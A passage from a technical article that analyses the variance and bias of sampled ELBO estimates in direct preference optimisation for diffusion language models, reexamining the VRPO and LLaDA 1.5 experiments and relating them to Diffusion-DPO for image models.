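$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla f(\hat s)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{C^2}{8}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla\hat s)$$

Only the factor of 2 is new. As the paper concludes, reducing the two variances on the right-hand side still limits the variance of the gradient.

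The printed inequality is in fact true even without the extra factor, although it needs a different proof. The variance of a random vector is half the mean squared distance between two independent copies of it. Let the copies have weights *w* and *w*′, with *w*′ the smaller, and directions *g* and *g*′. Their difference is *w*′(*g* − *g*′) + (*w* − *w*′)*g*, whose squared length is at most

$$\|g-g'\|^2 + \frac{C^2\,(w-w')^2}{1-w'^2}$$

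The weight changes by at most a quarter as much as the score, and by less when both weights are close to 1. The second term is therefore at most *C*²/8 times the squared difference between the two scores. Averaging over copies gives the printed bound.

Under the bound, sharing draws between the policy and the reference model helps only by lowering the score variance. It cannot lower Var(∇ŝ), because the reference model does not appear in ∇ŝ. This fits the ablation by Zhu and colleagues, in which sharing reduced the score variance about a thousandfold but the gradient variance only about fourfold. Reducing the noise in ∇ŝ requires more draws or better-chosen ones.

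Spreading the draws over different noise levels reduces the variance of the ELBO's gradient for the same reason that it reduces the variance of the ELBO estimate. The published paper gives the gradient variance as order 1/*n* however the draws are divided among noise levels, but this is wrong if all the draws share one level.

The two terms here describe how weights and directions vary between draws for one preference pair. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar split for ordinary DPO, but its terms describe how they vary between pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) derives gradient bounds for feedback on single responses.

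### The hidden penalty on score variance

The gradient of the plug-in loss is biased only relative to the ELBO-based loss. The noise levels and maskings come from distributions that do not depend on the network's parameters, so averaging over draws and taking the gradient can swap places:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(\hat s)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat s)\big]$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that this exchange is valid if the gradients are bounded. It means that each training step uses an unbiased gradient of the expected plug-in loss. Training with a fixed sampling budget is therefore ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a slightly different objective, which the quadratic approximation from the previous section makes explicit:

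$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat s)\big] \;\approx\; -\log\sigma(s) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$$

The second term penalises score variance, and its gradient contains both parts of the bias. Differentiating the factor σ(*s*)σ(−*s*) gives the error in the average weight. Differentiating the variance gives the covariance part, because the gradient of Var(ŝ) is twice the covariance between ŝ and ∇ŝ.

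What the penalty discourages depends on whether the two models share draws. If they do, let *D* be the policy's value for a masked copy of a response minus the reference model's value for the same copy. The score variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) = \frac{\beta^2}{n}\big[\mathrm{Var}(D_w) + \mathrm{Var}(D_l)\big]$$

The penalty is zero for a policy that changes the value of every masked copy by the same amount, however large the change. It discourages changes concentrated on a few noise levels or maskings.

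The effect is tiny when differences between noise levels are gradual. Suppose training raises the ELBO of a preferred response by 2 nats, leaves the rejected one unchanged, and uses β = 0.2 with a single draw. There is no penalty if the increase is 2 at every noise level, but if it is 4*t* at noise level *t*, and so concentrated on heavily masked copies, the penalty adds 0.006 to a loss of 0.513.

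A more abrupt change can have a much larger effect. In the second section's example, the ELBO of a two-token rejected response fell by 1.86 while its log-likelihood fell by only 0.04, because one of its two unmasking orders became nearly impossible. Suppose the probability of the correct first token, with the second visible, fell to a fiftieth of its former value, while the probability of the second token, with the first visible, rose by a fifth. A quarter of single-draw estimates would then fall by 7.8, another quarter would rise by 0.4, and the rest would not change. The ELBO-based loss falls from 0.693 to 0.524, but the expected plug-in loss falls only to 0.577.

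In this example, the penalty from sampling noise cancels almost a third of the reward for exploiting the bound gap. With eight draws, the penalty shrinks to about 4% of the reward. Using more draws therefore brings training closer to the ELBO-based loss, but it also weakens an unintended penalty on changes that barely affect the likelihood. The same penalty discourages raising the one weak prediction that makes a preferred response unlikely, because that change is uneven too.

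Without shared draws, the penalty applies to the variance of the policy's own ELBO estimates. Most of this variance comes from the difference between lightly and heavily masked copies. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the policy's predictions for these copies more alike, even if this does nothing to separate the preferred response from the rejected one.

### When noise overwhelms the weight

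The quadratic approximation fails when the noise is large. Let τ be the standard deviation of the estimated score. If τ is much larger than 1, nearly all estimates are so far from zero that the weight is close to either 0 or 1. The average weight is then roughly the probability that the estimated score is negative. For normally distributed noise it takes these values:

| True score | No noise | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | τ = 47 |
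|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The last column matches the score noise that Zhu and colleagues measured without shared draws. If every pair had normal noise of that size, DPO would no longer concentrate on the pairs that still need work. A pair with a score of 6 would get almost the same average weight as a new pair, although exact DPO would practically ignore it. The weights for negative scores mirror those in the table, so a wrongly ranked pair with a score of −3 would have its weight cut from 0.95 to 0.53.

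In this range, the expected loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat s)\big] \;\approx\; 0.40\,\tau - \tfrac12\,s$$

as long as the true score is small compared with τ. The second term rewards every increase in the score at the same rate. The exact loss rewards further increases less and less, and this is how DPO keeps the policy near the reference model, since its loss contains no separate penalty for moving away.

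When labellers disagree, noise in the estimated score weakens the loss's restraint on how far the policy moves from the reference model. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer response A to response B. The exact DPO loss is lowest at a score of 1.4, where σ(*s*) = 0.8. With β = 0.2, the policy's log-likelihood ratio between A and B then differs from the reference model's by 7 nats. If the noise has a fixed standard deviation of 5, the expected plug-in loss is lowest at a score of 4.5, which corresponds to a difference of 22 nats. With a standard deviation of 47, it is lowest at a score of about 40, or 200 nats.

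Because of the first term of the approximation, reducing noise lowers the loss even if the true score stays the same. Lowering τ from 47 to 46 cuts the loss by 0.40, as much as raising the true score by 0.8. Without shared draws, this happens through the weights. The estimated score tends to be negative when the policy's copy of the preferred response happens to be heavily masked, or its copy of the rejected response lightly masked. These draws get a weight near 1 and the opposite ones a weight near 0, so the weights depend on chance in the masking rather than on the state of the pair. Training therefore raises the policy's predictions mainly on heavily masked preferred responses and lowers them mainly on lightly masked rejected ones.

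All this is derived from the loss formula, assuming normally distributed noise. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of weights saturating because of noise in a diffusion model. The nearest evidence comes from models with exact likelihoods.

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked the weight during ordinary DPO training of Llama-3-8B. It started fairly high, then fell gradually and levelled off. In one run, the average of σ(*s*)σ(−*s*) fell from 0.250 during the first 83 steps to 0.237 over the rest of training. If all pairs had the same score, this would correspond to a weight of about 0.39. The average weight was therefore not far from the 0.5 that extreme noise would produce, and the main loss from saturation might be the differences between pairs, which an average does not show.

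A weight that stays high is not necessarily harmful in itself. Qu and colleagues deliberately kept it from falling by adjusting β during training, which raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, from 19.2% to 22.7%. But their method uses one β for the whole batch, so pairs with lower scores still get larger weights, a difference that noise removes.

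*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) is the closest parallel for the weaker restraint. Kruzhilov interprets β as the inverse of a noise scale in the preferences, so a small β corresponds to noisy labels and a flat weight. But β also multiplies the whole gradient, so a small β slows training. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent, the final divergence from the reference model was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. At much smaller values of β, the policy hardly moved.

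Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that removes this slowdown. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes a linear reward for separating the two responses, which he describes as less regularised. Score noise has a similar effect because it flattens the weight without changing the factor β in the gradient. By this analogy, very noisy DPO should move further from the reference model than exact DPO, unless the learning rate or the length of training limits the movement first.

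A direct test would be to compute the weights for the same pairs twice with a partly trained diffusion model, once with the usual number of draws and once with several hundred. If noise dominates, the first set of weights would cluster near 0 and 1 and be almost unrelated to the second.

### How close training can get to the ELBO-based optimum

Since the gradient is unbiased for the expected plug-in loss, longer training should approach a minimum of that loss and not of the ELBO-based loss. The difference is limited. Let *F* be the ELBO-based loss averaged over all pairs, with its minimum at θ<sub>F</sub>, and *G* the expected plug-in loss, with its minimum at θ<sub>G</sub>. The nonlinearity bias lies between zero and one eighth of the score variance, so

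$$F(\theta_G) \;\le\; G(\theta_G) \;\le\; G(\theta_F) \;\le\; F(\theta_F) + \tfrac18\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat s)$$

where the last term is the average score variance at θ<sub>F</sub>. If that variance is 1 for a single draw, the best policy for the plug-in loss with eight draws has an ELBO-based loss at most 0.016 above the optimum. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the loss surface, but it applies to the global minimum, which training a large network may never reach.

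Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent for Conditional Stochastic Optimization*, study training on nested losses of this kind with the plug-in gradient from *n* inner samples. For convex problems, their limit on the error remaining after *T* steps has two terms. One falls as 1/√*T*, and the other is a floor that depends only on the inner samples. With the curvature of the DPO loss, the floor is a quarter of the largest score variance. This is twice the limit above because their theorem allows a bias of either sign.

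They also prove that a better analysis could not remove the floor. For any number of steps, there is a convex problem with a smooth outer function on which an error of order 1/*n* remains. Approaching the optimum of the original loss therefore requires increasing *n*, which can start small and grow during training, for instance in proportion to √*t* at step *t*. Such a schedule would suit DPO with shared draws, where the score variance starts at zero.

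Neural network losses are not convex, and the guarantees for them are much weaker. For weakly convex losses, which become convex after adding a sufficiently large quadratic term, Hu and colleagues guarantee only reaching a point where a smoothed version of the loss has a gradient of size at most ε. If the outer function has limited curvature, this takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps with 1/ε² inner samples each. Halving ε therefore requires 16 times as many steps and 4 times as many samples per step, or 64 times the computation. If only the outer function's slope is limited, halving ε requires 256 times the computation.

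One of their experiments uses almost exactly the ELBO-based loss. It fits a logistic regression with ten parameters, where each example's features are visible only through noisy copies and the loss applies −log σ to a score computed from their average. With a million noisy copies to spend in total, they tuned the number per example:

| Variance of the copies | Best number of copies per example | Remaining error in the loss |
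|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00018 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.00033 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.00150 |

At low noise, a few copies per example were enough, and the rest of the budget was better spent on more steps. Only the noisiest case justified a large inner average. The model is tiny and its score is linear in the parameters, so the numbers do not carry over to DPO, but the trade-off should.

### Why larger batches leave the bias in place

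A developer with a fixed amount of computation per step can use more pairs or more draws per pair. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying SGD with Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, analysed this choice for training that samples both the data and the noise within each example. For *m* examples with *n* independent noise samples each, and a dataset much larger than *m*, the variance of the gradient is

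$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{m\,n} + \frac{\text{variance between examples}}{m}$$

Using more examples reduces both the variance from noise and the variance between examples, while drawing more noise samples per example reduces only the variance from noise. Suppose the noise variance is 8, the variance between examples is 4, and each step is limited to 512 network evaluations. Using 64 examples with eight samples each gives a variance of 0.078, and using 512 examples with one sample each gives 0.023. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples before adding noise samples.

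This advice is incomplete for DPO because the analysis behind it assumes that each example's gradient is unbiased however many noise samples it uses. The DPO gradient is unbiased only for the expected plug-in loss, which changes with the number of samples *n*. Going from eight samples to one makes the penalty on score variance about eight times as large at moderate noise. The gradient is then less noisy, but it estimates the gradient of an objective further from the ELBO-based loss.

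As with the loss, averaging over more pairs reduces the noise in the gradient but does not correct its bias. In the one-parameter example, the noise from the draws in a batch of 64 such pairs has a standard deviation of 0.013, about the same size as the bias of 0.012. Some of the bias may cancel in a real batch, because pairs with different scores can have gradient biases in different directions.

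Many training runs go through a shuffled dataset instead of drawing each batch independently, and this affects the two kinds of noise differently. For strongly convex losses, Kim and colleagues show that shuffling reduces the number of steps needed to overcome the variance between examples from order 1/ε to 1/√ε, where ε is the target error in the parameters. The noise within each example, which comes from the ELBO estimates, still requires order 1/ε steps because each pass draws new estimates. In a long run on the same pairs, this noise can therefore slow training more than the choice of pairs does, even if the choice of pairs contributes more variance to any single step.

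## What the LLaDA experiments measured

The training of LLaDA 1.5 offers a check on these predictions, because Zhu and colleagues measured the noise in the score, the loss and the gradient as well as the finished model's performance. They started from LLaDA 8B Instruct, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, and also used it as the reference model. They trained for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs with β = 0.2. About 35% of the pairs were creative writing, 18% knowledge questions, 14% mathematics and 5% code. Each ELBO estimate used eight shared draws, each at its own noise level.

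The loss also contained a supervised fine-tuning term with a weight of 0.05, added for stability, so the objective was not purely DPO. The run took about 405 hours of H100 GPU time. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues report that this was less than 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training. They did not search for better hyperparameters because they lacked the hardware.

### Benchmark results

The main comparison is with "naive DPO", which uses a single draw per ELBO and separate draws for the policy and the reference model. The benchmarks cover mathematics (GSM8K and Math), programming (HumanEval and MBPP), graduate-level science (GPQA) and following explicit instructions (IFEval). GPT-4 grades open-ended answers for the last three benchmarks.

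| Benchmark | Starting model | Naive DPO | LLaDA 1.5 | Mean of three VRPO runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 82.9 (81.4 to 84.3) |
| Math | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 43.0 (42.2 to 43.8) |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 35.7 (33.1 to 38.3) |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 52.0 (50.3 to 53.7) |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 42.3 (40.4 to 44.1) |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 65.1 (62.8 to 67.4) |
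| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 | not repeated |
| AlignBench | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 | not repeated |
| MT-Bench | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 | not repeated |

LLaDA 1.5 beat naive DPO on all nine benchmarks. Naive DPO improved on the starting model in five and did worse in four. LLaDA 1.5 used roughly eight times as much computation, because it took eight draws where naive DPO took one. Naive DPO might have done better if it had been given the same computation for larger batches or more passes over the data.

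For the last column, Zhu and colleagues repeated VRPO training with two more random seeds. The resulting interval lies clearly above the starting model's score on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. On Math its lower end equals that score, and on GPQA and MBPP the interval includes it. The published model beat the three-run mean on five of the six benchmarks, so the average gain over the starting model drops from 2.9 points to 2.4 when all three runs are included. The intervals cover the randomness of training but not the uncertainty from small test sets. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 2.6 points there is about four problems. Naive DPO had only one run, so its variation between seeds is unknown.

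The gains also depend on how the model generates text. Zhu and colleagues tested three decoders on three benchmarks, and each cell gives the score before and after VRPO:

| Decoder | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.2 → 55.7 | 12.2 → 17.1 | 55.2 → 59.4 |
| Most confident tokens first | 69.4 → 70.3 | 49.4 → 47.0 | 62.2 → 60.1 |
| Blocks from left to right | 78.6 → 83.3 | 47.6 → 52.4 | 61.7 → 66.2 |

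VRPO improved scores on all three benchmarks when the model decoded tokens in random order, which is the process the ELBO describes, and when it decoded block by block. When the model decoded tokens in order of confidence across the whole response, VRPO lowered two of the three scores. This fits the earlier point that a higher ELBO need not improve every decoder. For the main results, Zhu and colleagues used the best decoder, answer length and block length for each benchmark. They chose these settings separately for the starting model and LLaDA 1.5, apparently using the benchmarks themselves, which tends to inflate both models' scores.

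To check the results from the private training data, they also trained the same starting model on Math Step DPO 10K, a public set of mathematical preference pairs. Naive DPO lowered GSM8K from 78.6 to 77.1 and Math from 42.2 to 42.1, while VRPO raised them to 78.8 and 42.6. The standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment was 0.6 points on GSM8K. VRPO's gain of 0.2 is well within that, while naive DPO's loss of 1.5 is more than twice as large. The replication is therefore better evidence that VRPO avoids damage than that it improves the model.

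### The ablation

Zhu and colleagues trained models with six sampling configurations to separate the effects of VRPO's techniques. They estimated the variances from 128 preference pairs, repeating each calculation eight times with new draws. The last column of this table is the mean of the seven benchmarks scored out of 100. The starting model averages 45.2 and naive DPO averages 45.7.

| Noise levels × maskings | Shared draws | Score variance | Loss variance | Gradient variance | Mean benchmark score |
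|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 0.087 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 0.032 | 4.7 | 46.5 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 0.0073 | 2.5 | 47.2 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 0.0031 | 2.5 | 47.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 0.0026 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2183.7 | 62.0 | 10.6 | 47.1 |

Sharing draws has by far the largest effect on the score variance. With four draws, it reduces the variance from 2183.7 to 2.2, a factor of 993. The earlier estimate of the correlation ρ as 1 − 1/993, or 0.999, comes from this factor. Without sharing, it would take about 4,000 draws per ELBO to match the variance of four shared draws.

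A score variance of 2183.7 at β = 0.2 implies that each four-draw ELBO estimate has a standard deviation of about 117 nats. When the two models share draws, the difference between their estimates for one response has a standard deviation of only about 5 nats.

The separately measured correlation was 0.999985 at step 20, 0.999848 at step 100 and 0.999152 in the finished model. As explained earlier, Zhu and colleagues apparently calculated it across examples, so it is weak evidence about noise. However, 1 − ρ grew 57-fold after step 20. If the spread of ELBOs between examples stayed about the same, 1 − ρ is proportional to the variance of the difference between the two models, so the typical difference became about 7.5 times as large. The benefit of sharing draws therefore probably shrank during training, though it remained large.

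### Does the variance formula fit?

Two rows of the ablation are enough to estimate both parts of the variance formula. The 4 × 1 setting gives a single-draw total of 4 × 2.2 = 8.8. Combined with the 7.3 for 1 × 4, this puts the part from noise levels at 6.8 and the part from masks at 2.0. The other rows then test the formula:

| Noise levels × maskings | Predicted score variance | Measured score variance |
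|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 8 × 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 × 1 | 8.8 | 44.0 |

The first two predictions are reasonable, but the measured variance for a single draw is five times too high. A different split between noise levels and masks would not explain this, because averaging four independent draws must cut the variance to exactly a quarter. With a single-draw variance of 44.0, the variance should have been 11.0 in the 4 × 1 setting and 5.5 in the 8 × 1 setting. Sampling error is also too small to explain the discrepancy. If the noise were normal and all pairs equally noisy, 128 pairs with eight repeats would give the average variance to within about 5%.

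One possible reason is a few extreme estimates. If ten of the 1,024 scores were off by 60, they would add 35 to the average variance, which is the whole excess. Errors this large can arise when a draw masks very few tokens. If a draw masks one token of a 600-token response, the *L*/*l* weight multiplies that token's log-probability by 600, so a difference of 0.5 nats between the models becomes 300 nats, or 60 in the score.

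Nearly all the extreme scores would have to be too high, because even a single score that was too low by 60 would push the loss variance above the measured 0.087. Errors in this direction are plausible in DPO, since training can make a few tokens of a rejected response very unlikely, and a draw that masks one of them then gives a very high score.

A second possible reason is that the rows come from different models. Zhu and colleagues say they used a checkpoint from VRPO training, but not whether they used the same one for every setting. If they measured each setting on the model trained with it, the single-draw policy might have moved further from the reference. A difference 2.2 times as large would produce five times the variance. The table would then partly compare policies instead of estimators.

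The gradient variance does not have this anomaly. Multiplying it by the number of draws gives 13.0 for one draw, 10.0 for four and 12.8 for eight, close to the expected constant. By the same calculation, noise levels account for 77% of the single-draw variance in the score, but only 29% in the gradient. This explains why spreading four draws over four noise levels cuts the score variance by a factor of 3.3 but the gradient variance by only 1.9.

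### Why the gradient hardly notices

Dropping shared draws multiplied the score variance by 993 but the gradient variance by only 4.2, from 2.5 to 10.6. VRPO's bound on the gradient variance allows a far larger increase, because its first term, *C*²/8 times the score variance, reaches 273*C*². However, the gradient variance can never exceed *C*², because the length of ∇ŝ is at most *C* and the weight σ(−ŝ) is at most 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for any score variance above 8.

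The limited weight explains the small increase, since sharing affects the gradient only through the weight, and extreme noise can do no more than push it to 0 or 1. Suppose the weight is always 0.4 with shared draws, and without them it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the direction. Let *V* be the variance of ∇ŝ and *m* the length of its mean. The variance of the gradient then changes as follows:

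$$0.16\,V \;\longrightarrow\; 0.50\,V + 0.25\,m^2$$

The measured factor of 4.2 requires *m*² to be 0.71*V*, an ordinary value. This model is only rough, because the true weights differ between pairs and depend somewhat on the direction, but it can turn a thousandfold increase into a fourfold one without any special assumption.

Zhu and colleagues write that lower score variance generally goes with better task performance. This holds for the mean benchmark score among the settings that share draws. But the setting without sharing has about 50 times the score variance of the setting with a single shared draw, and its mean benchmark score is higher, 47.1 against 46.4. Its gradient variance is slightly lower, 10.6 against 13.0. Across all six settings, the ranking by gradient variance matches the ranking by mean benchmark score better than the ranking by score variance does. With one training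 run per setting, differences of half a point may be due to chance.

Naive DPO differs from the 1 × 1 setting only in using separate draws, so comparing the two gives a second test of sharing. Sharing raised the scores on four benchmarks, lowered them on four and left one unchanged. It raised HumanEval by 2.4 points and IFEval by 1.9, but lowered MBPP by 0.8 and GSM8K by 0.6. With four draws, sharing raised six scores and lowered two. Going from one draw to four improved all nine scores with sharing and seven without it. These results fit the earlier finding that sharing does not change the noise in the gradient's direction.

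### The improvement on Arena-Hard

Without shared draws, the Arena-Hard score rose from 13.9 to 15.6, the highest of any setting and above LLaDA 1.5's 14.3. Zhu and colleagues argue that variance reduction improves optimisation, but that benchmark scores also depend on how well the model generalises. They suggest that separate draws might expose the model to "a broader diversity of data patterns".

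This is hard to reconcile with how sharing works. Whether the maskings are shared or separate, the policy trains on four random maskings of each response, drawn from the same distribution. Separate draws only give the reference model different maskings, and the reference model does not learn. The policy's inputs are therefore equally varied, and only the weight given to each pair changes.

Another possible explanation is that saturated weights let the policy move further from the reference model. A bigger change in style could raise the judge's scores on Arena-Hard while damaging more fragile skills. HumanEval did fall from 51.2 to 47.0, a drop of seven problems. Comparing how far the two policies had moved from the reference would test this explanation.

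Chance alone may explain the result. In the one-draw setting, using separate draws had the opposite effect, lowering the Arena-Hard score from 13.5 to 11.9. Zhu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their repeated runs because the judging model adds its own variation.

### Upward bias in the loss curves

Because the bias is difficult to measure in practice, Zhu and colleagues use their toy experiment to illustrate it in the ablation, but their training curves also contain strong evidence of it. The curves for shared draws are plotted on an axis marked from 0.4 to 1.0, while the two without sharing are plotted on an axis marked from 10 to 70.

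Before the first update, the ELBO-based loss is exactly 0.693, so any excess over that in the average plug-in loss is nonlinearity bias. The earlier calculation with normal noise gave an average loss of about 19 for four separate draws. A single draw doubles the standard deviation, which raises the average to about 37. Bias alone can therefore account for losses of this size. If the losses reflected the true scores, the policies would overwhelmingly favour the rejected responses, but the four-draw model ended up better than the starting model on most benchmarks.

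The bias is easy to measure before the first update, by averaging the loss over many pairs and subtracting 0.693. With shared draws, the bias starts at zero, so measuring it would require comparing the loss later in training with one estimated from a much larger sampling budget.

For shared draws, the variances can be used to estimate the later bias roughly. The bias is at most one eighth of the score variance, which is 0.28 with four draws and 0.13 with eight. A bias that large would not be negligible next to losses between 0.4 and 1.0, but the actual bias is probably smaller. When the noise is small, the ratio of loss variance to score variance equals the square of the weight, which gives a weight of 0.04 with four draws. The noise therefore seems to be greatest on pairs that the policy already separates well, where the loss is nearly flat. With that weight, the bias is about 0.04 under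 the quadratic approximation.

Zhu and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of 16 and may have averaged the loss over each batch before computing its variance. Without sharing, normal noise around a score of 0 would give a loss variance of about 744 for one pair, or about 47 for an average over 16 pairs. The reported value is 62.0. If they averaged over batches, the weight in the previous calculation becomes 0.15 and the bias about 0.14.

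Zhu and colleagues also cite the lower final loss as a sign of better optimisation. But the same policy has a lower expected plug-in loss when its score is less noisy, so the loss curves combine the policy's improvement with the reduction in bias. Comparing the policies would require evaluating them all on the same pairs with the same large number of draws.

The batch size used for the curves is also unclear. With 64 pairs per step, one pass over the data would take almost 5,500 steps, but the plot ends at 500. It may show only the first part of training. Alternatively, the batch size of 64 may count sequences rather than pairs, since the implementation packs several examples into each sequence. Each step would then contain about 700 pairs, and averaging over that many would reduce the noise relative to the bias.

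### Gradient noise at fixed noise levels

Full gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model were too large to store, so Zhu and colleagues recorded them for one weight matrix in the first of the network's 32 layers. That matrix holds about 0.6% of the parameters. The factor of 4.2 could differ in later layers, although the limit on the weight applies to all of them.

The test with fixed noise levels, mentioned earlier, gave these variances:

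| Noise level | Score variance | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 16.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.26 | 7.8 |

They report using the same estimator settings as in the ablation, whose base configuration has four draws. With those settings, the gradient variances at fixed levels cannot be consistent with the 2.5 measured at random levels. Fixing the level removes one source of noise, so the average variance over fixed levels cannot exceed the variance at random levels. Yet interpolating between the four values gives an average of about 6, even if the variance is assumed to be zero below 0.2 and above 0.8.

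The figures would agree if the test used one masking per estimate. Their average is 10.6, below the 13.0 that the ablation gives for a single draw at a random level. A different checkpoint could also explain the conflict.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that differences between noise levels matter much less than the reductions from VRPO. This is true for the score, where the variances differ by a factor of two while sharing reduces the variance a thousandfold. For the gradient, the variances also differ by a factor of about two, but sharing reduces the variance only by a factor of 4.2, so choosing the noise levels carefully could still help. *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* does this for the general training of masked diffusion models. It separates the noise due to the masking pattern, the masking rate and the data, and proposes sampling harder masking rates more often while taking smaller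 steps on them.

None of these measurements concerns the bound gap, which is the difference between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. *d-TreeRPO* (2025) criticises VRPO because reducing variance does not account for this gap.

### VRPO in other models

A comparison from another group comes from Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AR-MAP*, who trained two other diffusion language models with VRPO, using eight shared draws. On the 8-billion-parameter SDAR model, they compared it with a plain DPO baseline:

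| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MATH500 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 31.3 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| IFEval | 59.4 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 41.1 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.3 | 50.5 | 55.3 |

VRPO did better on five of the six benchmarks, with the largest gains on the two that use a judge. It also scored higher on Arena-Hard with Dream-7B, 81.8 to 71.2. These scores are not comparable with the Arena-Hard results for LLaDA 1.5, because Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and reported how often it rated an answer at least as helpful as the baseline's, which counts ties as wins.

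The size of VRPO's advantage is uncertain because the description of the DPO baseline is incomplete. Lin and colleagues do not say how many draws it used. They also print its loss with the logarithm of a ratio of ELBOs, although ELBOs are already on a logarithmic scale and should be subtracted. This may be a misprint, but if their code does the same, the baseline is not the naive DPO of the LLaDA experiments.

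Lin and colleagues' own method trains a related autoregressive model with exact likelihoods, then scales the resulting change in weights and adds it to the diffusion model. It averaged 72.2 on SDAR, compared with 70.3 for VRPO and 66.7 for DPO. VRPO's extra draws occur only during training, so generation afterwards takes the same compute, contrary to Lin and colleagues' claim that the draws make inference less efficient. They also object that the draws require a prohibitive amount of compute.

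*DIFFA-2* (2026), which applies VRPO to a diffusion language model for audio, uses a smaller sampling budget of four draws and gives the policy and the reference model identical masks. In the LLaDA ablation, going from four shared draws to eight raised the mean benchmark score by only 0.4 points while about doubling the computation.

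## Image diffusion models and the average taken outside the logarithm

VRPO averages several draws before applying the log-sigmoid. Diffusion-DPO, the standard method for image models, uses one draw per pair. Its loss estimate still has no nonlinearity bias because Wallace, Dang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, changed the target to an upper bound on the ELBO-based loss. This bound already includes the bias that a one-draw estimate of the ELBO-based loss would have.

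Image diffusion models use Gaussian noise where text diffusion models use masks. The forward process mixes a clean image *y*<sub>0</sub> with random noise ε to give *y*<sub>t</sub> = α<sub>t</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub> + σ<sub>t</sub>ε. The timestep *t* runs from 1, where the image is almost intact, to *T*, often 1,000, where it is almost pure noise. A network predicts the noise in *y*<sub>t</sub>, and the reverse process uses this prediction to sample a slightly cleaner image *y*<sub>t−1</sub>. A draw here consists of one timestep *t* and one noise sample ε.

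### From whole paths to four denoising errors

The likelihood of an image is an intractable integral over every denoising path that could have produced it. The probability of one complete path, *y*<sub>0:T</sub>, is easy to compute because it is a product of Gaussian steps. Diffusion-DPO therefore starts from paths. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation.

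It begins by giving each path a reward and defining an image's reward as the average over the paths by which the policy could have reached it. The penalty for leaving the reference model now compares distributions over paths instead of images. This step is a bound: the divergence between paths equals the divergence between images plus a non-negative term for differences in the route taken. The optimal policy has the same form as in ordinary DPO, and the normalising constant cancels again:

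$$\ell_{\text{path}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^w_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^w_{0:T})} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^l_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^l_{0:T})}\right]\right)$$

The average runs over the policy's own paths to the two images, and nobody can sample these directly. Wallace and colleagues replace them with forward paths, made by adding noise to the finished images. This is an approximation, and it can move the loss in either direction. It also leads back to familiar quantities, because over forward paths *q* the average log-ratio for an image is exactly a difference between two ELBOs:

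$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T})}\right] = B_\theta(y_0) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_0)$$

The expression inside the log-sigmoid is then the preference score *s*, and the loss is the ELBO-based loss. The policy's own paths would not have given the exact log-likelihood ratio either, because they would have added a term for the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's paths leading to that image. Replacing the policy's paths exchanges this error for the change in the bound gap. Both errors are zero at the start of training.

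*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids the replacement by defining an image's reward as an average over forward paths. This moves the approximation into the reinforcement-learning objective, because the policy's expected path reward matches its expected image reward only if the policy's own paths resemble the forward ones.

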